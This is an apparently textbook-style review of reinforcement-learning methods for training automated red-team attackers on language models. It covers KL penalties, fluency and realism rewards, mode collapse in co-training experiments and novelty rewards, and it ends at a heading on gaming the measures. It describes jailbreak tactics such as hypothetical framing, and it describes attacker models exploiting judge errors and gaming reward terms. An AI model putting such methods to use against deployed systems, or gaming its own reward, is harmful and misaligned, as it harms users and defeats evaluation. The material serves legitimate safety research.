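Perez and colleagues reported a similar trade-off in 2022. They combined the two parts of the loss with weights α for the KL penalty and 1 − α for the reinforcement-learning term, which corresponds to a β of α/(1 − α). Before any training, 3.7% of the questions drew offensive replies. At α = 0.3 the rate was over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". At α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as a set written by paid human adversaries. The questions at α = 0.3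 were still fluent, so in that experiment weakening the penalty reduced variety before readability.

A developer can also choose a better reference model. Perez and colleagues measured divergence from a model they had already fine-tuned on successful questions, so their penalty pulled the attacker towards the kind of text that had succeeded before. The drawback is that the fine-tuned model wrote less varied questions than the same model did before fine-tuning, when they only showed it examples.

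### The gibberish penalty and the entropy bonus

A separate fluency score reduces the need to rely on the KL penalty, weighted by β, to keep text fluent. When Hong and colleagues moved from film reviews to instructions, they wanted texts that a user might plausibly type, and they thought the KL penalty at β = 0.001 was not enough. They added a public classifier that recognises random characters, strings of unrelated words, and milder cases such as ungrammatical sentences. They then subtracted the classifier's probability that the text was gibberish from the attacker's reward.

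In the three-family example, suppose the classifier is certain about the garbled strings. Their reward falls from 0.9 to −0.1, and at β = 0.1 they almost disappear. Cookbook questions then make up 99.7% of the output, so the attacks are fluent but lack diversity.

Hong and colleagues found the penalty easy to keep low. By their account, every method brought it to about 0.1 or less, although the inequality they print points the other way. A penalty this easy to keep low may be a shallow test of fluency. Their attacker sometimes sent an unfinished sentence to Dolly-v2-7B, one of the targets, exploiting that model's tendency to continue a text instead of treating it as an instruction. Either the classifier accepted these fragments or the penalty was too small to discourage them. Zhao and colleagues keep the same kind of classifier but require a minimum score.

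Hong and colleagues also used an entropy bonus, which adds −λ × log π(x) to the reward for each text. Averaged over the attacker's output, −log π(x) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable that output is. The bonus therefore rewards the attacker for spreading its probability over many texts. They included it because it moves the attacker towards a uniform distribution, and so lets it move away from a poor reference model.

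The same pull works against fluency. Repeating the earlier derivation with the bonus included gives

π*(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(β/(β+λ)) × exp( R(x)/(β+λ) )

The exponent on the reference model's probability is now less than 1, which narrows the gap between likely and unlikely texts. With the values Hong and colleagues chose, β = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the exponent is 1/11. If two texts earn the same reward and the reference model assigns one of them a probability a million times lower, the optimal attacker would write it only about 3.5 times less often. A training run of ordinary length stops well short of that optimum, but it still moves the attacker towards a uniform distribution over token sequences, almost all of which are nonsense.

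In the bread example, adding a bonus of λ = 0.1 at β = 0.1 raises the share of garbled strings from 23% to 34%, if each family counts as a single text. The real effect would be larger because there are far more garbled strings than fluent questions.

In the experiments, using the bonus alone slightly raised the success rate and the variety of meaning but did not change the overlap in wording. Weights below 1.0 gave similar results, but the success rate fell considerably at 1.0. These measurements cover only success and variety, so they do not show how much the bonus reduced fluency.

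### Rewarding likely text directly

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, put perplexity into the reward itself. They borrowed the idea from adaptive stress testing, a method from driving and robotics that searches for failures a system is likely to reach from a normal state. Their normal state is a harmless conversation from Reddit. The attacker adds a continuation, and the target, a language model without safety training, continues from there. The reward is

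α × U(answer) + ζ × U(attack and answer together) + γ × log p(attack | conversation) / length

U is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The second term covers cases where the attack and the answer are harmless separately but unsafe together. The third term is the negative logarithm of the attack's perplexity, computed from the target's probabilities. Perplexity divides the attack's total log-probability by its length. Without this division, shorter attacks would tend to score higher, because every extra token lowers the total probability of a text. The division also means that one very odd phrase lowers the score less when the attack contains many predictable words.

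The researchers used identity preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of texts, instead of PPO or GRPO. At each turn the attacker wrote two continuations, and training made it favour texts like the one with the higher reward. They repeated this with fresh conversations as the attacker improved.

The main test used Llama 3.1 8B as the target, with γ = 0.25. The classifier rated 39.0% of answers as more likely unsafe than safe for the trained attacker, compared with 7.4% for the best competing method and 2.6% for an untrained model. The average log perplexity was 3.667 for the trained attacker and 3.067 for the untrained model. Hardy and colleagues describe this as almost no change, which is generous, because it means a perplexity of about 39 instead of 21. An attacker fine-tuned on a set of toxic prompts had a lower log perplexity than theirs, at 3.527, although they say that their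 method beat every competitor on likelihood. The success result is much stronger than the likelihood result, but it comes from a single run and relies on the same classifier that supplied the reward.

The researchers also varied γ between 0 and 1 to change the weight on perplexity. With little weight on perplexity, the attacks became more successful but their text became less likely, and intermediate values of γ gave trade-offs between the two. Yet when the researchers sorted finished attacks by perplexity, the likelier ones succeeded more often for every method they tried. Both findings can hold because likely texts may succeed more often on average even if the texts with the highest reward are unlikely ones, which an attacker trained only on success would seek out.

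Hardy and colleagues want likely attacks partly because they expect such attacks to be more useful for safety tuning. In a small test, they trained GPT-2 to prefer an untrained model's continuations to the attacker's. Its average unsafety score fell from 0.160 to 0.076 in one set of conversations and from 0.082 to 0.046 in another. They report no comparison with a model trained on unlikely attacks, so the test cannot show that the attacks' likelihood contributed to the improvement.

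They also caution that likelihood is not the same as fluency. In their measurements, human-written attacks had a log perplexity above 4.2, higher than text from either the trained or the untrained model. A perplexity reward teaches the attacker to write like the scoring model, which is more predictable than people are. This is a serious limitation for a developer interested in real users, who make typing mistakes, leave out context and ask about odd things.

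### Asking what a real user would write

One way around the problem is to ask a judge whether a text could be real. The closest available evidence is from a different task, and it is discouraging. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict what an agent's software environment would return, and tried a "Turing-test" reward in which a judge decided whether a prediction could plausibly have come from a real environment. Training barely converged, mainly because the judge rejected too many acceptable predictions. A judge of whether a user could have written a question might be just as strict, leaving the attacker few rewards to learn from.

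Writing attacks in an ordinary user's voice can also make them less successful. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) used prompts, without reinforcement learning, to rewrite attacks in the voices of invented people. Expert red-teamer personas alone had a success rate of 0.16, about 45% above the baseline method. Ordinary-user personas alone fell below the baseline, though their texts were more varied. A developer who cares about everyday failures might reasonably accept the lower success rate.

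Work on behaviour elicitation, which looks for prompts that bring out a stated behaviour, gives the KL penalty a more principled interpretation. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025) train an attacker to approximate the posterior distribution over prompts, given that the target showed a certain behaviour. By Bayes' rule, this posterior is proportional to the prior probability of a prompt multiplied by the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour. The optimum derived above has this form if β is 1, the reward is the logarithm of the success probability, and the reference model is the prior.

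Suppose the rewards in the bread example are success probabilities and the reference model writes the three families as often as users do. The posterior is then 0% ordinary questions, 89% cookbook questions and 11% garbled strings, the same proportions as in the failures users would meet. The KL penalty therefore steers the generator toward realistic failures to the extent that the reference model resembles the users. A general language model asked to write test questions may not resemble them closely.

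Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and an 85% success rate in provoking false statements. They describe the resulting strategies as varied and understandable to people, which is a weaker claim than saying users would write them.

Some of the same researchers work at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, which has trained attackers with reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts for open-weight models including Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5, as its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* explains. Realism makes the reward scarcer, because a natural question seldom makes a good model fail. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce describes a smoother reward that takes samples from a second model, called a proposal model, and computes a lower bound on how readily the target shows the behaviour. A standard bound of this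 kind uses a proposal model q that writes only failing answers:

log P(failure | x) ≥ average over y from q of [ log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) ]

Suppose q always writes the same Fahrenheit answer. The recipe assistant would give that answer to one bread question with probability 1 in 10,000 and to a reworded version with probability 1 in 1,000. Ten sampled answers to each question would almost certainly contain no failures, so both questions would earn zero. The bound gives −9.2 for the first and −6.9 for the second, and the attacker can learn from the difference. Calculating the bound requires the target's token probabilities, which a developer can get from an open-weight model or one of its own models.

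*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring each query for naturalness by having the attacker write descriptions of query categories, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." A separate model, trained on public collections of real user queries, writes several queries that fit each description. The target answers them, a reward model scores how badly each answer breaks a stated principle, and the attacker's reward combines these scores. Reinforcement learning changes only the category writer, so it cannot distort the wording of the queries. A single odd query also cannot earn much reward, because the reward depends on the whole category.

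The reward also includes a filter that measures how openly a query asks for bad behaviour, an aspect of realism that fluency scores miss. A rude reply is a less surprising failure when the question was also rude. Queries can become more overt during training. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, 2.3% of the untrained attacker's questions were themselves offensive, compared with up to 19% after reinforcement learning.

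Rahn and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini, against 12 principles. With the same number of queries, their reinforcement-learning method found worse violations than random sampling from natural categories. They found, for example, that questions about future technology were far more likely to draw claims of AI supremacy when the user wrote in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Each query is natural, but training can still favour combinations of language, format and topic that few users would choose. A second method, without reinforcement learning, had a strong language model repeatedly summarise the best queries so far into a new category. It tended to find bad categories sooner, especially when the number of queries was small.

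## Why maximising reward leads to mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when an attacker narrows its output to a few nearly identical texts or tactics. Training the attacker on success alone pushes it toward mode collapse, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

### The argument for collapse

Without a KL penalty, the objective for one attacker prompt is the expected reward, J(π) = Σ π(x) R(x). This is an average of the rewards weighted by the attacker's probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest reward of any single text. An attacker that always writes the highest-reward text reaches that maximum. If one text has a strictly higher reward than the rest, any attacker that sometimes writes something else gets a lower expected reward.

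Suppose the recipe assistant gives a Fahrenheit temperature in 60% of its answers to a question about an American cookbook, and in 59% to a question about an oven imported from Texas. An attacker that asks each question half the time gets an average reward of 0.595. Asking only the cookbook question raises this to 0.600, but the developer then doesn't find out that the oven question also elicits Fahrenheit temperatures.

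Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum would still be a single text even if the algorithm had tried every possible text and the reward measured exactly what the developer wanted. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself.

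The argument is weaker when texts have the same expected reward. If both questions succeed 60% of the time, every mixture of them, including an even split, has an expected reward of exactly 0.60. Maximising expected reward then favours neither keeping the variety nor abandoning it, so if the attacker moves away from an even split, something else must be the cause.

Sampling noise can cause mode collapse, because the algorithm learns only from texts that the attacker happens to write. Suppose 2% of the attacker's questions mention the Texan oven, and it writes 16 questions for each prompt. In 72% of groups, none of the 16 will mention the oven. A successful cookbook question can gain probability in those groups, and since probabilities must add up to 1, the oven question will tend to lose some. If all 16 questions succeed, GRPO makes no change, so the oven question doesn't regain what it lost.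 A tactic that becomes rare by chance is sampled less often, so it has fewer opportunities to recover.

A head start can have the same effect without any noise. Imagine a simplified attacker with one adjustable parameter for each text, which it converts to probabilities with a softmax, the function language models use to choose tokens. Under the exact policy gradient, the logarithm of π(a)/π(b) changes at a rate proportional to

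π(a) × (R(a) − J) − π(b) × (R(b) − J)

If the two texts earn the same reward R, this equals (π(a) − π(b)) × (R − J). The more common text therefore keeps growing relative to the other as long as the attacker's average reward J is below R. Suppose two questions always succeed and start at 20% and 10% of the output, while everything else always fails. By the time 90% of attacks succeed, the first question is about five times as common as the second, and at 99% about fourteen times. Other update rules preserve the original two-to-one ratio, so the optimiser causes this part of the problem.

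### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

With a KL penalty, the objective is no longer linear in the attacker's probabilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised objective has a unique optimum, which gives every text a nonzero probability as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the trained model cannot collapse. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a Bayesian prior, as Li and colleagues do, and think this explains how penalised training can preserve fluency and diversity.

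The proof is sound, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same optimum to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. At that optimum, a difference in reward multiplies the reference model's odds between two texts by exp(difference/β). At β = 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model asks the cookbook and oven questions equally often, and the cookbook question earns 0.01 more reward, the optimal attacker asks about the oven once for every 22,000 cookbook questions, so even an algorithm that optimised this objective perfectly would produce a collapsed attacker.

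When two questions earn equal reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model generates the cookbook question 100 times as often as the oven question, so does the optimal attacker, whatever the value of β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make rare tactics more likely relative to common ones that work equally well.

The objective can also explain only a limited amount of narrowing when all successful texts earn the same reward. This happens, for example, when the reward is 1 or 0 and the target always gives the same answer to the same text. As β approaches zero, the optimum then approaches the reference model with its failures removed and its successes in their original proportions. Any narrowing beyond that must be caused by something other than the objective.

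*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one cause of mode collapse. A neural network may be unable to represent the paper's ideal, which it calls the filtered model. Adjusting the network to make many successful texts more probable may also raise the probability of similar texts that fail. When β is small, these failures count for more than lost variety, and training can drift towards a few texts that reliably succeed. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

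A more familiar explanation is that policy-gradient training implicitly minimises the reverse KL divergence, which runs from the attacker to an ideal distribution. This direction heavily penalises writing texts that the ideal distribution excludes, but is more tolerant of missing whole groups of good ones. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), GRPO's KL penalty limits drift from the reference model but does not stop the attacker from settling on one group of high-reward texts. GX-Chen and colleagues think the reverse-KL explanation neglects the importance of β and reward size. The two accounts are compatible, because an attacker that matches the ideal distribution exactly has zero divergence in either direction, and the direction matters when the attacker cannot match it.

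Korbak and colleagues separate choosing the distribution a model should have from getting the model to approximate it, which helps to locate the cause of mode collapse. With no KL penalty, or with a weak one and unequal rewards, the cause is the objective, which specifies a narrow distribution. With a KL penalty and equal rewards, the objective only preserves the reference model's preferences, and further narrowing comes from the optimiser or the limits of the network.

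GX-Chen and colleagues tested a remedy that changes only the reward. It gives a good but rare text enough extra reward to make it as probable, at the optimum, as a good text the reference model writes often. For the oven question, which the reference model writes 100 times less often, the extra reward at β = 0.001 would be 0.001 × log 100, or about 0.005. They report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. This is good evidence that the objective caused much of the collapse in those tasks. Attack generation may be harder, because the remedy would also give extra reward to rare texts that the judge wrongly marked as successes.

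### Collapse of wording, topic and tactic

Most of the attackers described below lost variety in some respects but kept it in others. They stopped well short of repeating a single text forever, although the argument, taken literally, implies that an attacker would do so.

If the recipe attacker's wording collapses, it repeatedly generates "How hot should the oven be for a white loaf?", changing a word at most. If its topic collapses, it generates only questions about sourdough, though the wording and the tactics for drawing out a Fahrenheit temperature still vary. If its tactic collapses, it may generate freshly worded questions about rye, focaccia and hot cross buns, but they all include the claim that the recipe comes from an American cookbook. Safety tuning on this last set could teach the assistant to handle prompts that mention an American cookbook but not prompts that mention a Texan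 oven.

Self-BLEU detects repeated wording but can miss a repeated topic or tactic. Embedding distance can fall when wording, topics or tactics become less varied, so a drop does not show which of them changed. Identifying a repeated tactic usually requires a person or a model to label the tactic in each attack.

### Two early cases

In a 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, the attacker's questions collapsed onto a narrow range of topics. Both the attacker and the target were versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 drew offensive replies. The researchers fine-tuned it on questions that had drawn such replies, making only one pass to preserve diversity, and then applied reinforcement learning, in which an output without a question mark received a reward of −3.

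Perez and colleagues included a KL penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing to a single text, and tried weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. The penalty prevented this, but at the lowest weight most questions still contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask what people would do if nobody could see them.

The logarithmic reward probably contributed. When the classifier's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.99, a reward of −log(1 − p) increases by 3.9. If the penalty applied to whole questions, this increase would multiply a question's odds at the optimum by about 350 with a weight of 0.4, and by about 9,200 with a weight of 0.3. A small change in the weight could therefore make the optimum much narrower.

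The reward also did not penalise offensive questions, which may be why the trained attackers asked more of them. Even so, offensive questions never exceeded 19% of the total, compared with 36% in the comparison set, which paid people wrote.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues added a diversity term to the reward because earlier attackers had collapsed. They used PPO to train GPT-2-large to write prompts that made GPT-2-xl (1.5 billion parameters) produce toxic text. The reward combined the judge's logit with the cosine distances between the prompts in each batch, computed from the target's internal representations. In two runs, an average of 31% of the target's completions were toxic, compared with less than 1% without adversarial prompts.

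When the researchers removed the diversity term, the attacker wrote repetitive prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions were toxic. This does not follow from the linearity argument, under which the optimum is a text that works. Either training got stuck before finding a good attack, or the attacker found an error in the judge that supplied the reward, but the paper does not establish which. In either case, the diversity term helped the attacker succeed as well as vary its output, presumably by making it try more texts.

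Even with the diversity term, the five examples that the paper prints from one of the two successful runs all begin with the same word. Both models were small even for 2023, so the experiment is better evidence that severe collapse can happen than of how often it happens in current attackers.

### Collapse when the target also learns

In *co-training*, the developer alternates between updating the attacker and updating the target. A developer might hope that this keeps the attacker varied, because once the target learns to resist one tactic, the attacker should have to find another.

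In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to co-train attackers of 7 and 14 billion parameters with a 7-billion-parameter target. The attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of framings, and two existing remedies for loss of entropy did not solve the problem. An adaptive entropy bonus increased diversity slightly but was difficult to tune. The other remedy stabilised the entropy of the attacker's token choices but left its main tactic unchanged, since token choices can vary while the tactic stays the same.

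Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow attacks also weakened the defence. The co-trained targets still failed at least 24% of tests from one collection of human-written jailbreaks, compared with about 10% for a rival method. The set-up may have caused part of the narrowing, because the reward included a score for following a strategy described in the attacker's prompt. The researchers suggest training with several such prompts, but did not try it.

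Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the narrowing with a simpler reward. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. For each of 96 goals from AdvBench, the attacker wrote 16 texts, and each text earned a reward of 1 if the judge marked the target's answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The attacker's prompt did not suggest a strategy. After every two attacker updates, the target received further training on successful attacks paired with short refusals, and on harmless requests paired with helpful answers.

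Tava measured within-goal spread, the average embedding distance between attacks written for the same goal, on 26 goals outside the training set. The table gives the spread after 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates, as a fraction of the untrained attacker's spread. The success rates are for the first attack on each goal against the original target.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
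| Remaining spread | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Remaining spread, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success rate before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The decline was not steady. In one run, the spread rose to 1.41 times its starting value after one update, and in another it rose to 1.66 times after two. A change of tactic could cause such a rise. If a share p of the attacks use a new tactic and the rest use the old one, two randomly chosen attacks will use different tactics with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when the change is half complete. Unstable early updates could also explain the rise. A developer who checked diversity only near the start of training could have concluded that collapse was not a problem. After eight updates, the first run had a spread of 1.08 and a success rate of 42%.

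The tactics also became more concentrated. An automated method assigned each successful attack to the nearest of seven tactic descriptions. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes and for 63.2% of those in the last three updates. Requests for the content in another format fell from 65.0% to 15.7%. At the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other tactics remained common.

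These differences are consistent with chance partly determining which tactic takes over. But the same tactic rose in all three runs, which suggests that it also had a real advantage, either against the target or with the judge.

The similar results across three runs make the narrowing credible for this pair of models, though its size is less certain. Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the spread was clearly below the study's threshold of 0.75 in every run. Stopping at that point can exaggerate an effect, and the spread had already recovered in the first run, rising from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18 before falling again.

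The attacks also grew longer, roughly doubling in length in two runs, and longer texts tend to have closer embeddings even before training. When attacks of similar length were compared, the spread still fell, but by less. The same embedding model was used to measure spread and assign the tactic labels, so the labels are not independent evidence. Nobody checked the tactics or the judge's decisions by hand.

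### Looking for the cause

Tava's second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), considered six possible causes of the reduction in diversity: the target's adaptation, a lasting advantage of some attacks over others, reinforcement by the reward, the selection of texts for each update, unusually large updates, and errors in the diversity measure. The study compared three versions of the training, with one run of each, and reanalysed the three earlier runs.

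| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Co-trained target, half the attacker's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining spread after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Remaining spread after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update with a spread below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of attacks succeeding after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker trained against a frozen target narrowed about as much as the co-trained one, so collapse does not require the target to adapt. Tava concludes that updating the target delays the narrowing by about six attacker updates but does not prevent it.

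The evidence for the delay is weaker. In the three earlier co-trained runs, the spread first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, compared with update 10 for the frozen target. But at update 12 their spread was between 0.70 and 0.76, well above the frozen target's 0.50. The frozen-target run also began with two very large updates, which may have started the narrowing earlier. It had already diverged from the co-trained run at the second update, before the target's first update made the two set-ups different. Each target update also lasted only about 12 optimisation steps, and longer ones might have had a different effect.

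The study's records suggest that collapse comes from the way the judge's score shapes the attacker's next texts. Successful attacks were less varied than valid attacks as a whole from the first update, and in all 72 updates of the earlier runs. An attack that most closely resembled a previous success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that most closely resembled a previous failure. This advantage also appeared with the frozen target, and was about the same size just after a target update as between updates. An algorithm that reinforces success will tend to produce more attacks like its past successes, whether their advantage comes from a weakness in the target or a preference of the judge.

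By the end of co-training, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. The attacker had largely stopped producing attacks that still worked about half the time, as the linearity argument predicts.

The overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed, even though the attacks' openings converged and the embedding distance fell by almost half. The attacks had shared very few such sequences from the start, so the measure was already near its limit. A developer who relied on word overlap would have missed the loss of diversity.

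The frozen-target run allows a rough check on how much of the narrowing the objective can explain. The target always gave its most probable answer, so in principle a given text always earned the same reward and all successful texts tied. A perfect optimiser would therefore have approached the filtered model described earlier. During the first 12 updates, the successful attacks had 79% to 92% of the spread of all valid attacks written in the same period. If these early figures are a fair guide to the filtered model, its spread would have been around 0.8 or 0.9, well above the final 0.52. This suggests that the optimiser or the network contributed a good deal of the narrowing. The comparison is loose because early successes were few, the two figures come from different goals, and the later attacks were longer.

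Tava rules out text selection as the cause of the narrowing, because the selected texts were as varied as the rest. Large updates were not the main cause, since the half-rate run narrowed even though it had none until near the end. The evidence that reinforcement by the reward caused the narrowing is only an association. The study did not vary the reward or measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more probable. In the earlier runs, how over-represented a tactic was among successes barely predicted its share at the next update. Tava suggests adding a reward term for differences between attacks and checking whether spread rises while success stays the same.

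## Rewards for diversity, and how they are gamed

A diversity reward gives the attacker extra reward for a text that differs from its other texts. A text's reward then depends on the attacker's other texts, so the argument that the best attacker repeats a single text no longer applies.

Suppose again that the cookbook question draws a Fahrenheit answer 60% of the time and the Texan-oven question 59%. The developer adds a bonus to each text's reward, equal to 0.1 times the text's average distance from the rest of the attacker's output, and the two questions are 0.5 apart. If the attacker asked only the cookbook question, that question would earn 0.60 and an oven question would earn 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.64, so training would lead the attacker to ask the oven question again. The two questions earn the same total, 0.62, when the cookbook question makes up 60% of the output.

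The oven question survives as long as the weight times the distance is larger than the gap in success. If the embedding model barely distinguishes the two questions and places them only 0.05 apart, the extra reward is 0.005, which is less than the gap of 0.01, and the oven question disappears.

### Four definitions of difference

Developers can compare a text with the rest of its batch, with everything the attacker has written, with the most similar earlier texts, or with a list of tactics. With d(x, x′) for embedding distance, the batch version is

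B(x) = average of d(x, x′) over the other texts x′ in the batch

Casper and colleagues used a reward of this kind, which gives no credit for differing from earlier batches. An attacker with eight questions that are far apart can therefore repeat them in every batch and collect the full reward each time.

The second version averages d(x, x′) over the history H, which holds all the attacker's past texts. A repeated text now slowly loses value. If H includes failed attacks, a tactic that the attacker first tried clumsily scores as less novel by the time it works.

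The third version averages only over the k past texts closest to x. The reward drops quickly when the generator repeats itself, but it is also low for a new tactic whose wording resembles an old attack.

For the fourth, a person or model labels each text with a tactic, and the attacker earns credit if few or no earlier texts have that label. Variation within a label earns nothing, and neither does a tactic missing from the list of labels, unless the labeller can add to the list.

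A developer can also apply a diversity reward to a sequence of attempts at one goal. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, attackers trained with such a reward produced more varied attacks as the sequence went on. Attackers without that training did not benefit from extra attempts, even though they were prompted to vary their attacks.

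### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong and colleagues brought novelty rewards to attack generation from research on exploration, where an agent earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They gave two reasons for the lack of variety in earlier attackers. Maximising success favours repetition, and nothing in the usual objective directs the attacker towards texts it has not yet written. They added the entropy bonus for the first problem and two novelty terms for the second. For an attack x and an answer y, the full reward is

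R(y) − β log( π(x) / π_ref(x) ) − λ_E log π(x) + λ_B B_words(x) + λ_C B_meaning(x)

B_words(x) = −average over n of BLEUₙ(x, H)

B_meaning(x) = −average over x′ in H of cos( φ(x), φ(x′) )

BLEUₙ measures how many n-word runs in x also occur in the history, and cos is cosine similarity. Hong and colleagues print both novelty terms as sums but say they have the same range as the success score, which is true only if the terms are averages. A sum over 10,000 past texts could reach the thousands and far outweigh a success score of at most 1.

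The attacker was GPT-2. In the film-review task, the target was another GPT-2 of the same size, fine-tuned on film reviews, and each method wrote about 100,000 texts. In the instruction task, each wrote about 40,000 texts for two targets trained to follow instructions, a version of GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7B. A hate-speech classifier supplied the success score. Hong and colleagues ran each method three times and compared four baselines:

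- reinforcement learning with only the success reward and the KL penalty;
- the same with the diversity term from Casper and colleagues;
- an untrained attacker with a prompt asking for provocative texts;
- an untrained attacker whose prompt also included earlier successes.

On film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker succeeded about as often as the other trained attackers, and its successful texts were more varied in wording and meaning. On instructions, it was more varied and succeeded more often, at every threshold for counting an answer as toxic. Hong and colleagues suggest that successes were harder to find in this task, so exploring more helped.

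They describe the diversity term from Casper and colleagues as rewarding varied answers from the target, but Casper and colleagues rewarded varied prompts. In the examples from Dolly, this baseline did repeat one question while the answers varied, which fits that description. If the implementation matched the description, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding varied prompts within a batch.

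A larger weakness of the diversity results is that Hong and colleagues evaluated diversity with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, and only their attacker had trained on both. The results show that it learned to raise these scores, but not that it found more tactics. Five of the nine prompts they print from the Dolly experiment concern sex, so the attacker may have varied its wording more than its topics.

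Hong and colleagues also tested the parts of the reward separately on film reviews. The word-overlap term alone improved both diversity measures, and combining both novelty terms with the entropy bonus gave the most variety. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random, from 0.7 to 2.0 helped much less. Of the weights they tried for each novelty term, 1.0 worked best, which they attribute to the terms having about the same range as the success score. They used the same weights throughout but warn that the right values may depend on the model and task, because novelty can dominate the reward.

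Their best-known result concerns Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model with extensive safety training. The attacker found 196 prompts whose answers a second classifier rated as toxic. The four examples in the main text are similar to one another and unconvincing. In one, the prompt was about the most important thing a child can do for a parent. The target's reply was a polite statement that the question was incoherent, and the classifier gave it an 85% probability of being toxic.

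In a pilot study, 16 people wrote 100 prompts for the same target, and no answer scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues call this surprising and take it as evidence for automation. But if the attacker wrote about 40,000 texts, as in the other instruction experiments, its 196 successes amount to a success rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time.

### Why an average over history goes stale

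Averaging over the history throws away most of what the history contains. If u(x) is the embedding of x scaled to length 1, and m is the average of the scaled embeddings of all past texts, then

average of cos( φ(x), φ(x′) ) over H = u(x) · m

The novelty reward depends on the history only through the single vector m, so two texts equally dissimilar to m earn the same reward, even if the attacker has written one a thousand times and never written the other.

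Suppose the recipe attacker has written 10,000 ordinary bread questions and then finds an outlier, a question about baking on a submarine, whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. After it repeats the submarine question 100 times, the average similarity is

(10,000 × 0.1 + 100 × 1) / 10,100 ≈ 0.109

The novelty reward has fallen by less than 0.01. If ordinary questions have an average similarity of 0.3 to each other, the attacker can repeat the submarine question about 2,200 times before an ordinary question would earn it as much reward.

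Zhao and colleagues derive a general limit. Once the history contains t texts, writing almost the same text again can lower the average-based reward by at most about 2/(t + 1), which is 0.0002 for 10,000 texts. They replace the average over the whole history with one over the nearest neighbours:

B(x) = −(1/k) × Σ cos( φ(x), φ(x′) ), summed over the k past texts most similar to x

They use k = 16. Once the attacker has written the submarine question 16 times, writing it again gets a reward of −1, the lowest possible value, because all 16 nearest neighbours are copies. A bread question whose nearest neighbours have a similarity of 0.7 now gets a higher reward.

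To test the choice of k, Zhao and colleagues kept the success rate near 69% and compared k = 1, k = 16 and the full history. They measured diversity by average embedding distance and by the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct texts calculated from all their pairwise similarities. Sets of texts with about the same average distance can have very different Vendi scores. If 100 texts consist of two unrelated questions, each copied 50 times, the average distance is about 0.5 and the Vendi score is 2. If all 100 texts differ and every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the average distance is also 0.5 but the Vendi score is about 19.

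| | k = 1 | k = 16 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.388 | 0.391 | 0.411 |
| Vendi score for meaning (rescaled) | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| Vendi score for wording (rescaled) | 0.899 | 0.964 | 0.896 |

Rewarding average distance from the full history gives the highest average distance, while using only the 16 nearest neighbours gives the highest Vendi scores. The gains in semantic diversity are no larger than the variation between the three runs, so this experiment supports using nearest neighbours less strongly than the mathematical argument does.

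Zhao and colleagues point out that the word-overlap reward does not lose its effect in this way. BLEU counts a run of words as repeated if any single past text contains it, so copying one text lowers the reward at once. But when the history is long, the reward also penalizes ordinary phrases. After 100,000 questions, the attacker has used most of them, including "how hot should the oven", and only unusual wording still counts as new.

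### How attackers game the measures

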